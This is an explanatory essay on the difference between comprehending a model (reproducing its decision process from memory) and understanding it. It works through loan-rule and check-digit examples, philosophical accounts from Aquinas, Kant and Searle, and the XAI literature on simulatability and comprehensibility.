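# Comprehending and understanding a model: what people take away from explanations, and how to test it

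## What is the difference between comprehending a model and understanding it?

In machine learning, a *model* is a procedure that turns the facts of a case into an output such as a decision or a prediction. A computer usually learns the procedure from data. For instance, a learning algorithm can build a model for loan decisions by adjusting the procedure until its outputs fit the records of past loans. An *explanation* is anything a person is shown or told to help them grasp a model or one of its decisions. It could be the full procedure on paper, a chart of the facts that most affected a decision, or a sentence in a refusal letter. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) often call the person who receives the explanation the explainee. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) pairs the explainee with an explainer, who can be a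 human being or an interactive program.

A successful explanation can give a person comprehension or understanding, which people easily confuse. *Comprehension*, in a strict sense suggested by the word's Latin root, is the ability to reproduce a model's decision process at will, without the model or the explanation at hand. *Understanding* is a looser grasp of what the model does and why, and it doesn't require the ability to reproduce any of the process. Buschmeier and colleagues grant that explaining can also fail, leaving a person with no understanding or with a false impression of it.

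### A loan rule and two customers

Imagine a lender that decides on small loans by going through three questions in a fixed order.

1. Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? If so, refuse.
2. Otherwise, is the applicant's monthly income more than three times the monthly repayment? If so, approve.
3. Otherwise, does the applicant have a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the applicant does not? If so, approve; if not, refuse.

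A clerk shows the rule on a card to two customers, Ruth and Omar, and talks them through it. A week later a neighbour asks each of them whether he would get a loan. He earns 2,400 a month and the repayment would be 900. He has not missed a payment, and his sister will be his guarantor. Ruth applies the rule step by step. He has no missed payments, so she checks his income. Three times 900 is 2,700, which is more than he earns, so she checks whether he has a guarantor. He does, and she predicts approval. Omar remembers the rule as "it looks at whether you can pay". To him 900 out of 2,400 seems a lot, so he predicts refusal.

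Omar has grasped that all three questions bear on whether the lender will be repaid, but he has trouble using the rule. Suppose he predicts approval whenever income is more than three times the repayment, and refusal otherwise. Three yes-or-no questions make eight kinds of applicant, and the lender refuses five of them: the four with a missed payment, and the one with a clean record, a low income and no guarantor. Omar agrees with the lender on five of the eight kinds. He is wrong about applicants like the neighbour, and about both kinds with a high income and a missed payment. Someone who had never heard of the rule and predicted refusal every time would also be right on five of the eight.

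Ruth comprehends the rule in the strict sense because she managed without a card in front of her. Had she needed to look, she would have been reading the model, which is a useful but different skill. She may still not understand the rule, since she may have no idea why the lender puts missed payments first.

The loan rule is a *transparent model* because the lender can write out the whole procedure and a customer can read it. An *opaque model* is one whose procedure is too large or too strange for a person to read. The usual example is a large neural network, which computes its output from millions of numbers or more, all set during training. Suppose the lender actually decides with such a network, and its engineers built the three questions afterwards to imitate it. The card is then a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that people see in place of the opaque one. Ruth still comprehends what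 is on the card, but how much that tells her about her neighbour's chances depends on the card's *faithfulness*, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) use the term fidelity for one common measure, the share of cases in which the simple model agrees with the complex one. This measure is incomplete, because a card and a network could agree on 95 applicants in 100 while computing their outputs in quite different ways. The card would then give Ruth a good imitation of the decisions but a wrong account of how the lender reaches them.

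*Simulatability* is researchers' term for how well a person can work out what a model will output. The neighbour's question was a small test of it. In a *forward simulation*, a person sees a new case and predicts the output. In a *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees a case and the model's output, then predicts the output after some fact has changed. If we tell Omar that the lender approved the neighbour and ask what would happen if the sister backed out, he may well get it right, since losing a guarantor plainly makes repayment less certain. If we ask what would happen if the neighbour kept his guarantor but had missed one payment last spring, Omar has little to go on. Either test can be done with or without the card in view, but only a test without it bears on comprehension in the strict sense.

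### Where the two words come from

Merriam-Webster traces *comprehend* through Anglo-French to the Latin *comprehendere*, from *com-* and *prehendere*, to grasp, and dates its first use in English to the 14th century. The prefix often means "together", though in many Latin compounds it merely strengthens the verb. *An Etymological Dictionary of Astronomy and Astrophysics* reads it as "together" and translates the Latin as "to take together, to unite; include; seize". Lewis and Short's *A Latin Dictionary* gives a more physical sense, to lay hold of something on all sides, with examples that include forceps gripping a tooth, troops occupying hills, the arrest of conspirators, and a graft that takes. Cicero also uses the verb for grasping something in memory, and for an opinion taking hold in listeners' minds, which Lewis and Short read as a metaphor from plants taking root. In English, by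 contrast, the mental sense seems to have come first, around 1340, while the sense of physically seizing something appeared later, remained rare and died out.

Other languages also have verbs for understanding that come from physical grasping. An Oxford University Press (2022) blog post on word origins gives as examples Dutch *begrijpen* and German *begreifen*, both related to English *grip*, and Russian *poniat'*, though Russian speakers no longer notice the grip in it.

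Saying that a person who comprehends a model "carries it with them" is an interpretation that no dictionary meaning of the word supports. It adds the idea that someone who has grasped the whole of a thing can take it away and use it elsewhere. Cicero's sense of grasping something in memory comes closer to this idea. So does a definition by Denis and Varenne (2022), in *Interprétabilité et explicabilité de phénomènes prédits par de l'apprentissage machine*, who write about machine learning and start from the Latin. On their account, a person comprehends a phenomenon or a calculation when the mind can grasp the whole of it and bring its successive or varied appearances under a single representation that is easy to conceive and recall. The mind must first have symbols for the various parts, then gather the parts through a unifying relation, often a mathematical one. They contrast this with explaining,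 which they derive from *explicare*, to unfold. An explanation lays a process out in stages to show how its parts connect, and comprehension brings them back together.

The phrase "easy to recall" is the part of Denis and Varenne's definition closest to the carrying gloss. Their definition still differs from the strict sense, because a person can meet either one without meeting the other. Ruth might have memorized the three questions as unconnected lines and still been able to run the rule. Conversely, someone could recall a unifying picture of a calculation but be unable to carry out each step. In *Opening the Pandora's (Black) Box of AI Made in Europe*, Denis and Martin bring the definition into a discussion of European regulation and argue that legislators should settle what such words mean before basing duties on them.

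The origin of *understand* is less clear. It is a native English word, from Old English *understandan*, but its literal sense of standing under something doesn't explain its meaning. According to World Wide Words' *Understand*, the prefix mostly meant "beneath" in Old English, as it does now, but it also had figurative senses, some of which are hard to sort out. One popular explanation is that *under* here means "among" or "between", so a person who understands a thing stands in the midst of it. Oxford University Press (2008) looks for an explanation in the word's Old English synonyms, *forstandan*, *undergetan*, *underniman* and *underthencan*. The last three combine *under* with the verbs for getting, taking and thinking.

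*Understanding Comprehension* (2019) describes an 1899 dispute between two scholars, Wood and Hempl, over where words for understanding come from. Wood complained that nobody had explained how *understand* and German *verstehen* got their meaning, and proposed that words for insight mostly develop from ideas of sharpness, grasping or separating. Hempl found this scheme "not quite satisfactory" and proposed separating, grasping, and taking in or swallowing. Because both lists include grasping, the history of *comprehend* and *understand* does not neatly contrast a word for physical grasping with a vaguer word for a mental act. Writers who want that contrast have to define it themselves.

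Graziani and colleagues defend the use of etymology with the word *clue*. It began as *clew*, a ball of thread such as the one Theseus used to get out of the Labyrinth, and knowing this deepens one's sense of the word. But people who ask for a clue now want helpful information. Graziani and colleagues also give the roots of *interpretable*, *explainable*, *transparent*, *intelligible* and several more, though not of *comprehend*, hoping to show why one term suits a context better than another. That aim seems about right, because a root can point to a distinction and make it easy to remember. But people don't have to use the word that way, and a root can support other definitions too: the Latin verb behind *comprehend* can also mean "arrest". Nor is a root evidence that people who can reproduce a model differ in any interesting way from people who merely see its point, which only tests on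 people can show.

### The strict sense before machine learning

However, the distinction has stronger historical support than dictionaries alone provide. Philosophers and theologians have long reserved *comprehend* for something more demanding than ordinary knowing, though they haven't all set the same requirements for it.

In the *Academica* (45 BC), Cicero describes how Zeno of Citium, the founder of Stoicism, explained knowledge with his hands. Zeno held out an open palm to represent an impression, curled his fingers slightly for assent, and made a fist for comprehension. Cicero adds that this last gesture gave Zeno his Greek term for comprehension, *katalepsis*, a grasping. Zeno then clamped his left hand hard around the fist to represent knowledge, which he said only the wise possess. People who quote the passage for the fist tend to leave out the other hand, which makes the grip secure.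 Comprehension in the strict sense must be more durable than what Zeno's fist represents, because a customer must still have the rule a week later, but it doesn't require a sage's wisdom.

Thomas Aquinas distinguishes two senses of "comprehend" in the *Summa Theologiae* (part I, question 12, article 7), from the 1260s, where he asks whether the blessed, who see the essence of God, comprehend him. In the strict sense, to comprehend a thing is to know it perfectly, which means knowing it as far as it can be known. In his example, a man who accepts as a probable opinion that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles does not comprehend this, because it can be proved and he lacks the proof, whereas someone who can prove it does. Comprehending in this sense means containing the thing known, and no finite mind can contain God. In the broader sense, comprehending is the opposite of pursuing,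 so anyone who has caught up with a thing and holds it comprehends it. The blessed comprehend God in this sense, since he is present to them and they can always see him.

Aquinas's two senses distinguish two things that Ruth has at once. She has the whole rule, which is his strict sense, and she can return to it whenever she likes, which is his broad sense. An auditor who read every line of the card on her desk with perfect attention but forgot it by evening would have the whole rule without being able to return to it. The two senses do not correspond to comprehending and understanding a model.

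John Donne used the strict sense of the word when he preached in 1628 that to comprehend a thing is to know it as well as it can be known. In a letter to Marin Mersenne on 27 May 1630, René Descartes defended his claim to know that God is the author of everything, including the eternal truths, but denied that he comprehended it. He wrote that we can touch a mountain with our hands but cannot put our arms around it as we could around a tree. To comprehend a thing is to embrace it in thought, but touching it in thought is enough to know it. On this view, whether a thing can be comprehended depends on how large it is and on who is trying to comprehend it. The loan rule is small enough to comprehend. A large neural network may be too large, but someone who has learned one true fact about how it works knows it in Descartes's sense.

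Immanuel Kant's *Logic*, which his pupil Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled and published in 1800, ranks comprehending above understanding. It distinguishes seven grades of cognition, the lowest of which is merely representing something. Understanding (*verstehen*), the fifth grade, is cognising a thing through concepts. Insight, the sixth, is cognising it through reason. Comprehending (*begreifen*, for which the text gives the Latin *comprehendere*), the seventh, is cognising a thing through reason to the degree that suffices for our purpose. According to Kant, we can understand much that we cannot comprehend. He also holds that all comprehension is relative to a purpose, and that nobody comprehends anything without qualification. A mathematician who proves a property of the circle comprehends it as well as anyone comprehends anything, but still does not comprehend how such a simple figure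 comes to have such properties.

That last remark applies to the loan rule. Ruth grasps the rule well enough to decide cases, but not well enough to say why the threshold is three times the repayment rather than four. If she needed to explain that, she has not comprehended the rule in Kant's sense, even if she applies it without error. None of these writers was thinking about running a procedure, so it would be a stretch to cite them all in support of a definition based on reproducing one. Aquinas comes closest, with his example of a geometer who can prove a theorem and so does not have to take it on trust.

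### How researchers use the words now

A reader who goes from this tradition to the XAI literature will find *comprehension* used inconsistently. Often it is interchangeable with *understanding*. Where authors define the two words, the definitions conflict, and some directly contradict the strict sense.

Buschmeier and colleagues nearly reverse this distinction. They divide understanding into comprehension, roughly "knowing that", and *enabledness*, or "knowing how", and each can be shallow or deep. Their example is a seven-line program that prints the counting song "99 bottles" with a while-loop, which repeats some lines for as long as a condition holds. A learner with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and that the lines repeat while the counter is above zero. A learner with deep comprehension also sees that the repeated lines themselves change the counter, notices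 that the program will print the ungrammatical "1 bottles", and realises that a while-loop could also keep retrying a download over a bad connection. Shallow enabledness is being able to make the song start at 77, while deep enabledness is being able to fix "1 bottles" by rearranging the lines and combining loops.

By this scheme, Omar's sentence about whether you can pay shows shallow comprehension, and Ruth's ability to decide the neighbour's case is enabledness. The reversal is not complete, because Ruth can also recite the rule, which is knowing that, and Buschmeier and colleagues hold that the two kinds generally depend on each other. Their own example shows this dependence, since it is hard to see how a learner would catch "1 bottles" without tracing the loop in their head down to its last rounds. The strict sense requires this kind of tracing, and this scheme counts it towards deep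 comprehension.

Some papers use "comprehensibility" to describe the system rather than a person. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications, define it as the ability of a learning algorithm to represent what it has learned in a form that humans can understand. They trace the idea to Ryszard Michalski, who wanted computers to produce symbolic descriptions like those of a human expert, with parts that a reader could take in as single "chunks". Because this ability is hard to quantify, they add, researchers normally use the model's complexity as a measure instead. By this definition, the comprehensibility of the loan rule is a property of the algorithm that produced it and does not depend on Ruth or Omar. But Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also say that understandability depends on both the model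 and the human, and they make the audience central to their definition of explainability. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) first treats comprehensibility as a property of the system and then, within a few paragraphs, defines it operationally by how accurately people classify new cases.

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, depart furthest from the strict sense. They call a system comprehensible if it accompanies its output with symbols, such as words or pictures, from which users can build their own account of how the input led to the result. The system can remain opaque. They compare it to a doctor who gives a diagnosis and points to a few high-level indicators without explaining how the tests work. A lender whose neural network printed "income; guarantor" beside each approval would have a comprehensible system in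 this sense, though nobody could reproduce its decisions.

*Comprehend* is also used for the process and *understand* for its result. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) treats comprehending as an action that can lead to understanding, and the astronomers' dictionary notes the same difference in ordinary English. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) instead contrasts comprehension, as immediate grasp, with reasoning in several steps, and claims that this contrast runs from Aristotle through Locke to Kant. Ruth's progress from question to question would then be reasoning, not comprehension. The paper draws on Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* and puts the faculty of understanding, *Verstand*, on the side of comprehension, but in the *Logic* Kant assigns comprehending to reason.

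Related terms are used just as inconsistently. Graziani and colleagues brought together 18 experts from fields including law, ethics, psychology and machine learning, and found that *transparent* meant one thing to developers and another in EU legislation. To developers, it suggested a system whose parts a person can grasp separately and whose workings a person can simulate. In the legislation, it meant giving people meaningful information about the underlying logic. They compare this to a vehicle, where technicians think of the pistons and how they combine into an engine, while legislators think of what a driver has to know to start, steer and stop it.

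## Can a person reproduce a model without understanding it, or understand it without reproducing it?

Both are possible, and both happen in ordinary work. Suppose Marta, a warehouse clerk, checks the four-digit part numbers that customers write on their orders. She has memorized a rule: multiply the second and fourth digits by three, add the first and third digits, and accept the number if the total ends in zero. For 4172 she gets 3 + 6 + 4 + 7 = 20 and accepts it. For 4173 she gets 23 and sends the order back. She never makes a mistake, but nobody has told her what the rule is for, and she assumes it separates old stock from new.

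The rule catches copying mistakes. The firm chose the last digit of every part number so that the total would end in zero. If a customer gets one digit wrong, the total changes by the size of the mistake or by three times that size. A digit can be off by at most nine, so neither change is a multiple of ten, and the total no longer ends in zero. A multiplier of five would work less well, because writing 3 for 1 in the second place would add ten. Tripling every other digit also catches most swaps of neighbouring digits. It misses swaps where the two digits differ by five. For example, if a customer writes 4127 instead of 4172, the total is 30, which still ends in zero. Grocery barcodes use the same scheme with more digits.

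Marta comprehends the rule in the strict sense, but she does not understand it. If her manager proposed dropping the multiplication to save time, she would see no reason to object, even though every swapped pair of digits would then go undetected.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Alan Turing wrote English-language programs during the Second World War for clerks called "computers", who did not need to know what the programs did. In 1948 he described a chess program for a "paper machine", a person following written steps. That person could produce decent moves without knowing that they were moves or that chess existed.

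### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, built his argument against "strong AI" around such a clerk. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Readers infer that he did not eat it, and the program could give the same answer.

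Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which is meaningless to him. He also has rules in English for matching symbols by shape and for handing certain symbols back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the symbols he hands back answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he knows what those words mean.

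One objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands Chinese, even if the man does not. Searle responds by having the man memorise the rules and all the symbols and do every calculation in his head, so that he can even work outdoors. The man now meets the strict definition of comprehension for an enormous procedure, but Searle maintains that he still understands no Chinese and has no idea that the story concerns a hamburger.

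The man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese or the stories, but Searle himself says that he understands the English rules perfectly well. The case shows that someone can run a procedure without knowing what its symbols are about, but it leaves open how well he understands the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes John Greco's distinction between the object that a person understands and the vehicle that represents it. A driver who looks at a fuel gauge is usually thinking about the fuel, but can also think about the gauge. Likewise, a person can use a machine learning model as a vehicle for understanding the weather, or study the model itself as the object.

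The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Searle's critics by how much they concede. Many grant that the man does not understand Chinese but hold that something else does. This group includes the systems reply and the virtual mind reply, which holds that running the program may create a separate agent. David Cole points out that if someone outside asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would express somebody else's memories and opinions, not Searle's, so Searle's ignorance does not show that nobody understands. On a related view, a man who memorised the program would be like a person with two personalities, one of whom speaks only Chinese.

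Other critics concede that this program produces no understanding and propose a different program. In the robot reply, the computer has a camera and limbs, which connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle answers that the man would only receive more symbols and would not know that they came from a camera. In the brain simulator reply, the program imitates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the nerves with water pipes whose valves the man opens and closes, and finds no understanding there either. Paul and Patricia Churchland distrust intuitions of this kind. They point out that someone who waved a magnet in a dark room and saw no glow might wrongly conclude that light has nothing to do with electromagnetism.

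A third group concedes nothing to Searle. They argue that we judge whether other people understand Chinese by their behavior, so we should judge the room the same way. Searle replies that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

This dispute is about machines, and most of the replies do little to help a person who wants to understand something. Even if the understanding belongs to a system or a virtual agent, the man still cannot tell anyone what the story was about. Tim Crane is more helpful. He thinks that if the man memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols mean. Marta might similarly discover the purpose of her rule if someone showed her a pile of rejected orders with the wrong digits circled.

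### Explaining an engine or a storm

A person can also understand how something works without being able to reproduce its exact behaviour. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, contrast a novice driver, who knows to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, with a skilled mechanic. The mechanic knows that the radiator cools a fluid, that the circulating fluid keeps the engine from overheating, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, and so can predict which repair will work. But the mechanic could not say what the temperature will be in ten seconds, which would require a lot of calculation from flow rates and heat losses.

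A weather forecaster can understand a storm without being able to calculate how it will develop. She can explain that a cold front pushes under warm, moist air and lifts it, and that the storm would be weaker if the air were drier, but she relies on a computer to calculate the next state of the atmosphere. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, once tried to do that calculation by hand. He spent about six weeks working out how the weather over central Europe had changed in six hours of a May day in 1910. He got a pressure change of 145 hectopascals, while the real pressure had hardly changed. Richardson understood the equations well, but small imbalances in his starting data had caused the error.

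A person can say something sensible about a process without understanding it. Omar had a plausible story about the loan rule too, but it did not help him predict decisions. The mechanic can use their story to work out correctly what would happen if a part failed.

### What the main accounts require

No leading account of understanding makes step-by-step reproduction necessary or sufficient. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, divide these accounts into model-based ones, where understanding depends on what is inside a person or system, and ability-based ones, where it consists of what they can do.

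The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the classic model-based account in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He proposed that people think by running small models of the world in their heads, each with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His examples included Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys that looks nothing like the sea but whose output rises and falls as the tide does. Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea in *Mental Models* (1983), arguing that to understand something is to have a working model of it in the mind. Such a model can leave out a lot. A viewer may think of a television as a box that shows moving pictures. A repairer's model has more parts, but even the designer can manage without the full theory of how light and matter interact.

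Reproduction comes closest to being necessary for understanding on the mental-model account, because a person has to be able to run the model in their head. But the mental model only has to reproduce the relations that matter to that person, so a forecaster's rough mental simulation of a storm is enough. Running a procedure is not sufficient for understanding, since the man in Searle's Chinese room can follow one for answering questions about restaurants while nothing in his head represents a restaurant.

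The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that a person understands a phenomenon when they grasp a correct explanation of it. In *Depth* (2008), he argues that a logical argument can represent a causal process, so a person who sees how the conclusion follows from the premises sees how the causes brought about the effect. On his account, an explanation leaves out every detail that made no difference to the outcome. Reproduction is then neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A complete simulation of a storm would contain many details that the explanation omits, and someone could work through all of them without noticing which ones mattered. Reciting the explanation isn't enough either, since Marta could memorize the sentence about multiples of ten and still not see why it is true.

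Alison Hills's account is about understanding *why* something is so, and she describes it as "cognitive control" over the reason. Someone may accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, and yet have only a dim sense of how the two are connected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists the six abilities that Hills requires:

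- to follow someone else's explanation;
- to explain the matter in one's own words;
- to draw the conclusion from the reason;
- to give the reason when told the conclusion;
- to draw the matching conclusion from a similar reason;
- to give the matching reason for a similar conclusion.

Marta does surprisingly well by this standard. She can explain that 4173 failed because its total is 23, and she can do the same for any other number. She has all six abilities when the question is why a number failed the check, but hardly any when it is why failed numbers contain mistakes. Reproducing a rule can therefore be enough for understanding why it gave a particular output, but not for understanding why it is a good rule. Reproduction also isn't necessary for understanding an output, since the mechanic has the same control over the reason an engine overheated.

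Henk de Regt comes closest to reversing the criterion. In work he began with Dennis Dieks, he holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without making exact calculations. One of their examples is a gas in a closed container. We can see without solving an equation that heating the gas makes its molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. To understand a phenomenon, scientists then need an explanation of it that draws on an intelligible theory and meets the usual standards of evidence and consistency. On this view, understanding doesn't require exact reproduction, and someone who could only calculate would not find the theory intelligible. Marta would pass only if she could see, before doing any sums, that a single wrong digit will always show up.

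*Understanding as representation manipulability* (Wilkenfeld, 2013) combines the two approaches. On this account, to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one can alter in useful ways, for instance by correcting small errors or adapting it to a similar case. Which alterations count depends on the context. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who understands the material in an introductory history class but not in a room full of experts. Reproduction is neither necessary nor sufficient in general, though Marta might qualify as understanding the model in a warehouse where nobody needs anything beyond "accept" or "reject". That seems too generous, and it supports the objection that we should speak of degrees of understanding instead of saying that a person has it in one context and lacks it in another. *Muddy understanding* (Wilkenfeld,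 2017) treats accurate representation and the abilities that come with intelligibility as separate standards, so a person can do well on one and badly on the other.

Some philosophers doubt that understanding needs special abilities. Christoph Kelp imagines an agent who knows everything, including what follows from what, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. If that agent understands everything, then understanding doesn't require manipulating anything. Someone who believes understanding requires abilities can deny that the agent understands, so the example is unlikely to persuade them. Kareem Khalifa makes a more modest objection. He accepts that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", since scientists use the same ones whenever they test an explanation against its rivals.

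### The case for reproduction

Three well-known remarks seem to favour reproduction as the criterion for understanding. The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico wrote in 1709 that we can demonstrate geometry because we make it, and that if we could demonstrate physics, we would be making nature. The following year he generalised this to the principle that the true and the made are interchangeable. Kant wrote to his former student Jakob Sigismund Beck in July 1794 that we can understand and communicate to others only what we can make ourselves. The physicist Richard Feynman had the line "What I cannot create, I do not understand" on his blackboard at Caltech when he died in 1988.

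Such a standard is attractive because it is hard to fake. A person who can rebuild a thing from nothing cannot be using a vague phrase to hide a gap in their knowledge. Kant and Feynman both treat being able to create a thing as necessary for understanding it. Marta can produce the result without understanding it, which is consistent with their claim. Her case could count against only Vico's principle, which holds that creating and understanding each imply the other.

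Even Vico has a good answer, because running a procedure is different from making one. His geometer builds a figure out of elements he has laid down himself. Kant's remark to Beck is about combining parts into a whole, which he thought the mind has to do for itself and cannot simply receive. Feynman was famous for working out known results in his own way, and another line on the same blackboard was a reminder to know how to solve every problem that has been solved. By "making" they all mean something like reconstruction. If Marta forgot her rule tonight, she could not devise it again, whereas the person who designed it could, perhaps with seven in place of three. Marta therefore comprehends the rule in the strict sense, but the three remarks support a more demanding standard.

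The more demanding standard also works poorly for weather forecasters, who can understand a storm but can't make one. Feynman himself gave a gentler test for such cases in his lectures on physics, where he quoted Paul Dirac as saying that he understood an equation if he could work out the character of its solutions without actually solving it. This is very nearly de Regt's criterion, and it conflicts with the line on Feynman's blackboard because it doesn't require people to be able to create what they understand.

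### Do changed cases remove the distinction?

Defenders of an ability view can reply that Marta has mastered too little. Robert Brandom, whom Queloz and Beckmann cite, argues that understanding is practical mastery. On his account, a mathematics student should practise the moves until she has mastered them, rather than wait for a feeling of insight. On this view, comprehension includes handling changed cases, and anyone who can handle enough of them understands.

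Chen and colleagues use an example to show that a changed case can reveal differences in understanding that test scores miss. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One looks the answer up in a table of past measurements and is right on 83% of the test. The other uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and is right on only 76% because the formula ignores air resistance. When asked about a time that is not in the table, the first system has no answer, while the second can still calculate one.

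This test distinguishes someone who has memorised a list from someone who knows a rule. If the firm issued a new part number, Marta could handle it, but a colleague who had only memorised the current ones could not. The test does not distinguish Marta from the designer, because her rule works for any four digits. If the firm changed the multiplier to seven, she would still apply the rule correctly. She would struggle only if someone asked whether seven would work as well as three. (It would, since seven times a number from one to nine is never a multiple of ten.) She could try every possible mistake on paper and count how many went undetected, and people do come to understand procedures by experimenting with them, but she would first need to know that she should count mistakes.

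The ability reply therefore narrows the distinction without removing it. A person who can run a procedure can answer any question about changed inputs by running it again, but that isn't enough to answer whether the procedure suits its purpose. If we defined comprehension to cover that question too, nobody could comprehend a model without understanding it, but we would need a new word for what Marta has. The forecaster would also remain a problem, because she can say which way a storm would change if the air were drier but can't compute the result.

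Queloz and Beckmann also object to equating understanding with mastery, because mastery is a matter of behaviour and understanding concerns how a person's mind is organised, which may differ considerably between two people with the same record. They think we have the concept of understanding because we need to decide whom to trust and learn from, usually before we have seen much of anyone's work. Asking someone to explain a principle or handle a hard case is quicker than collecting a long record, and a better guide to how they will cope with something new.

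### Is comprehension compression?

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote in 2006 that "comprehension is compression". On his view, to comprehend something is to find a shorter description of it that loses no information. A long string that goes ABABAB can be described by the instruction to repeat AB, but a random string has no description shorter than itself.

Marta's rule shows how this works. Suppose that the firm has issued 600 part numbers. A full list takes 2,400 digits. Anyone who has the rule can leave off the last digit of each number and work it out, since only one digit will bring the total to a multiple of ten. For 417 the first three digits contribute 14, so three times the last digit must end in 6, and the digit must be 2. The list shrinks to 1,800 digits plus the rule. In the notation that Queloz and Beckmann use, a model *M* compresses some data *D* if

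*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*) < *L*(*D*)

where *L* is the length of a description. Here *L*(*D*) is the 2,400 digits, *L*(*D*|*M*) is the 1,800 that remain once we have the rule, and *L*(*M*) is the length of the rule. The rule pays for itself if stating it takes less space than 600 digits, which it easily does.

The rule saves bits by making the last digit predictable. In information theory, an outcome with probability *P* carries −log₂*P* bits of information, so less likely outcomes take more bits to record. Without the rule, the last digit could equally be any of ten and takes about 3.3 bits, but the rule raises its probability to one, so it takes none.

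Queloz and Beckmann accept that comprehension and compression go together but deny that they are the same. In their definition, someone understands a domain if they have a mental model that is sensitive to its structure and that makes data in the domain easier to predict and compress. Because a person no longer needs to store what the model lets them predict, compression is a by-product of the model, which they call its "shadow". When Johannes Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary observations to three laws, he could also predict where Venus would be. A stenographer could have shortened Brahe's records by abbreviating recurring words without learning anything about Venus.

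One objection is that a zip program compresses text without understanding it. Queloz and Beckmann reply that even this program exploits real patterns, such as repeated strings and common letters, and conclude that we should ask *which* structure a compression depends on. Marta and the designer use the same rule, which shortens the list by the same amount for both, so no measure of compression could tell them apart. Asking about structure does, because Marta has grasped a pattern in the part numbers, while the designer has also grasped how that pattern interacts with people's mistakes. However, the reply implies that almost anything that compresses data has a little understanding, which Searle would not accept. Queloz and Beckmann's claim that the model comes first is also a proposal about how to describe understanding, which they support with definitions and examples but have not tested on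 people.

The shortest description is not always the easiest to use. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives with a single symbol, ↑, which means "not both". But "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer statements soon become unreadable. Queloz and Beckmann call this reduction a false economy for everyday reasoning, though a real insight into logic. A person who wants to memorize a procedure may likewise do better with a longer version that is easier to carry out.

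Queloz and Beckmann think people prefer to understand things through a few principles because a mental model has to do more than predict well. It also has to fit in memory and be easy to work with, and people must be able to show others that they have it and pass it on. A system that only has to predict doesn't face these other demands, so it can end up with what they call opaque understanding, which is accurate but too complicated to communicate. They place many neural networks and large climate models in this category.

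### Exact detail and gist

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd draw a related distinction in fuzzy-trace theory. They propose that people store information in memory in two forms at once, a *verbatim* representation that keeps the exact detail and a *gist* that keeps the meaning that matters to them. Broniatowski (2021) applies this to machine learning in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suppose a weather model puts the chance of rain at 6.1342%. Someone planning a day at the beach may remember the number, but will probably decide based on the gist, that there's essentially no chance of rain.

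Broniatowski uses the distinction to separate explanation from interpretation, which computer scientists often treat as equivalent. An explanation describes the process that produced an output and, in his words, "seeks to replicate the decision" in more detail. An interpretation describes what the output means for a person's goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. He ties interpretation directly to gist, but says only that explanations are closer to verbatim representations than interpretations are.

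Comprehension in the strict sense corresponds to verbatim knowledge, because a person who has kept only the gist of a rule will get some cases wrong. Understanding corresponds mostly, but not entirely, to gist. The mechanic knows how the thermostat affects the temperature, and Broniatowski would call this knowledge an explanation because it describes a mechanism, even though it contains no exact figures. Gist in his sense also depends on purpose, which Marta lacks. She has the detail but has attached the wrong meaning to it.

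Reyna and Brainerd's research also suggests how someone might lose the ability to reproduce a model but still understand it, because verbatim memory generally fades faster than gist. A clerk who learned the check from its designer might forget within a month which digits to triple, but still know years later that the check catches any single wrong digit.

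## How can comprehension be measured?

Ruth decided her neighbour's case a week after she last saw the lender's card. One case proves little, because a coin toss would have got it right half the time. Measuring comprehension takes more cases, more people and a way of scoring them. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines the comprehensibility of a program *P* to a population *S*, written *C*(*S*, *P*), as the mean accuracy with which people from *S*, "after brief study and without further sight", can use *P* to classify new material drawn at random from the program's domain.

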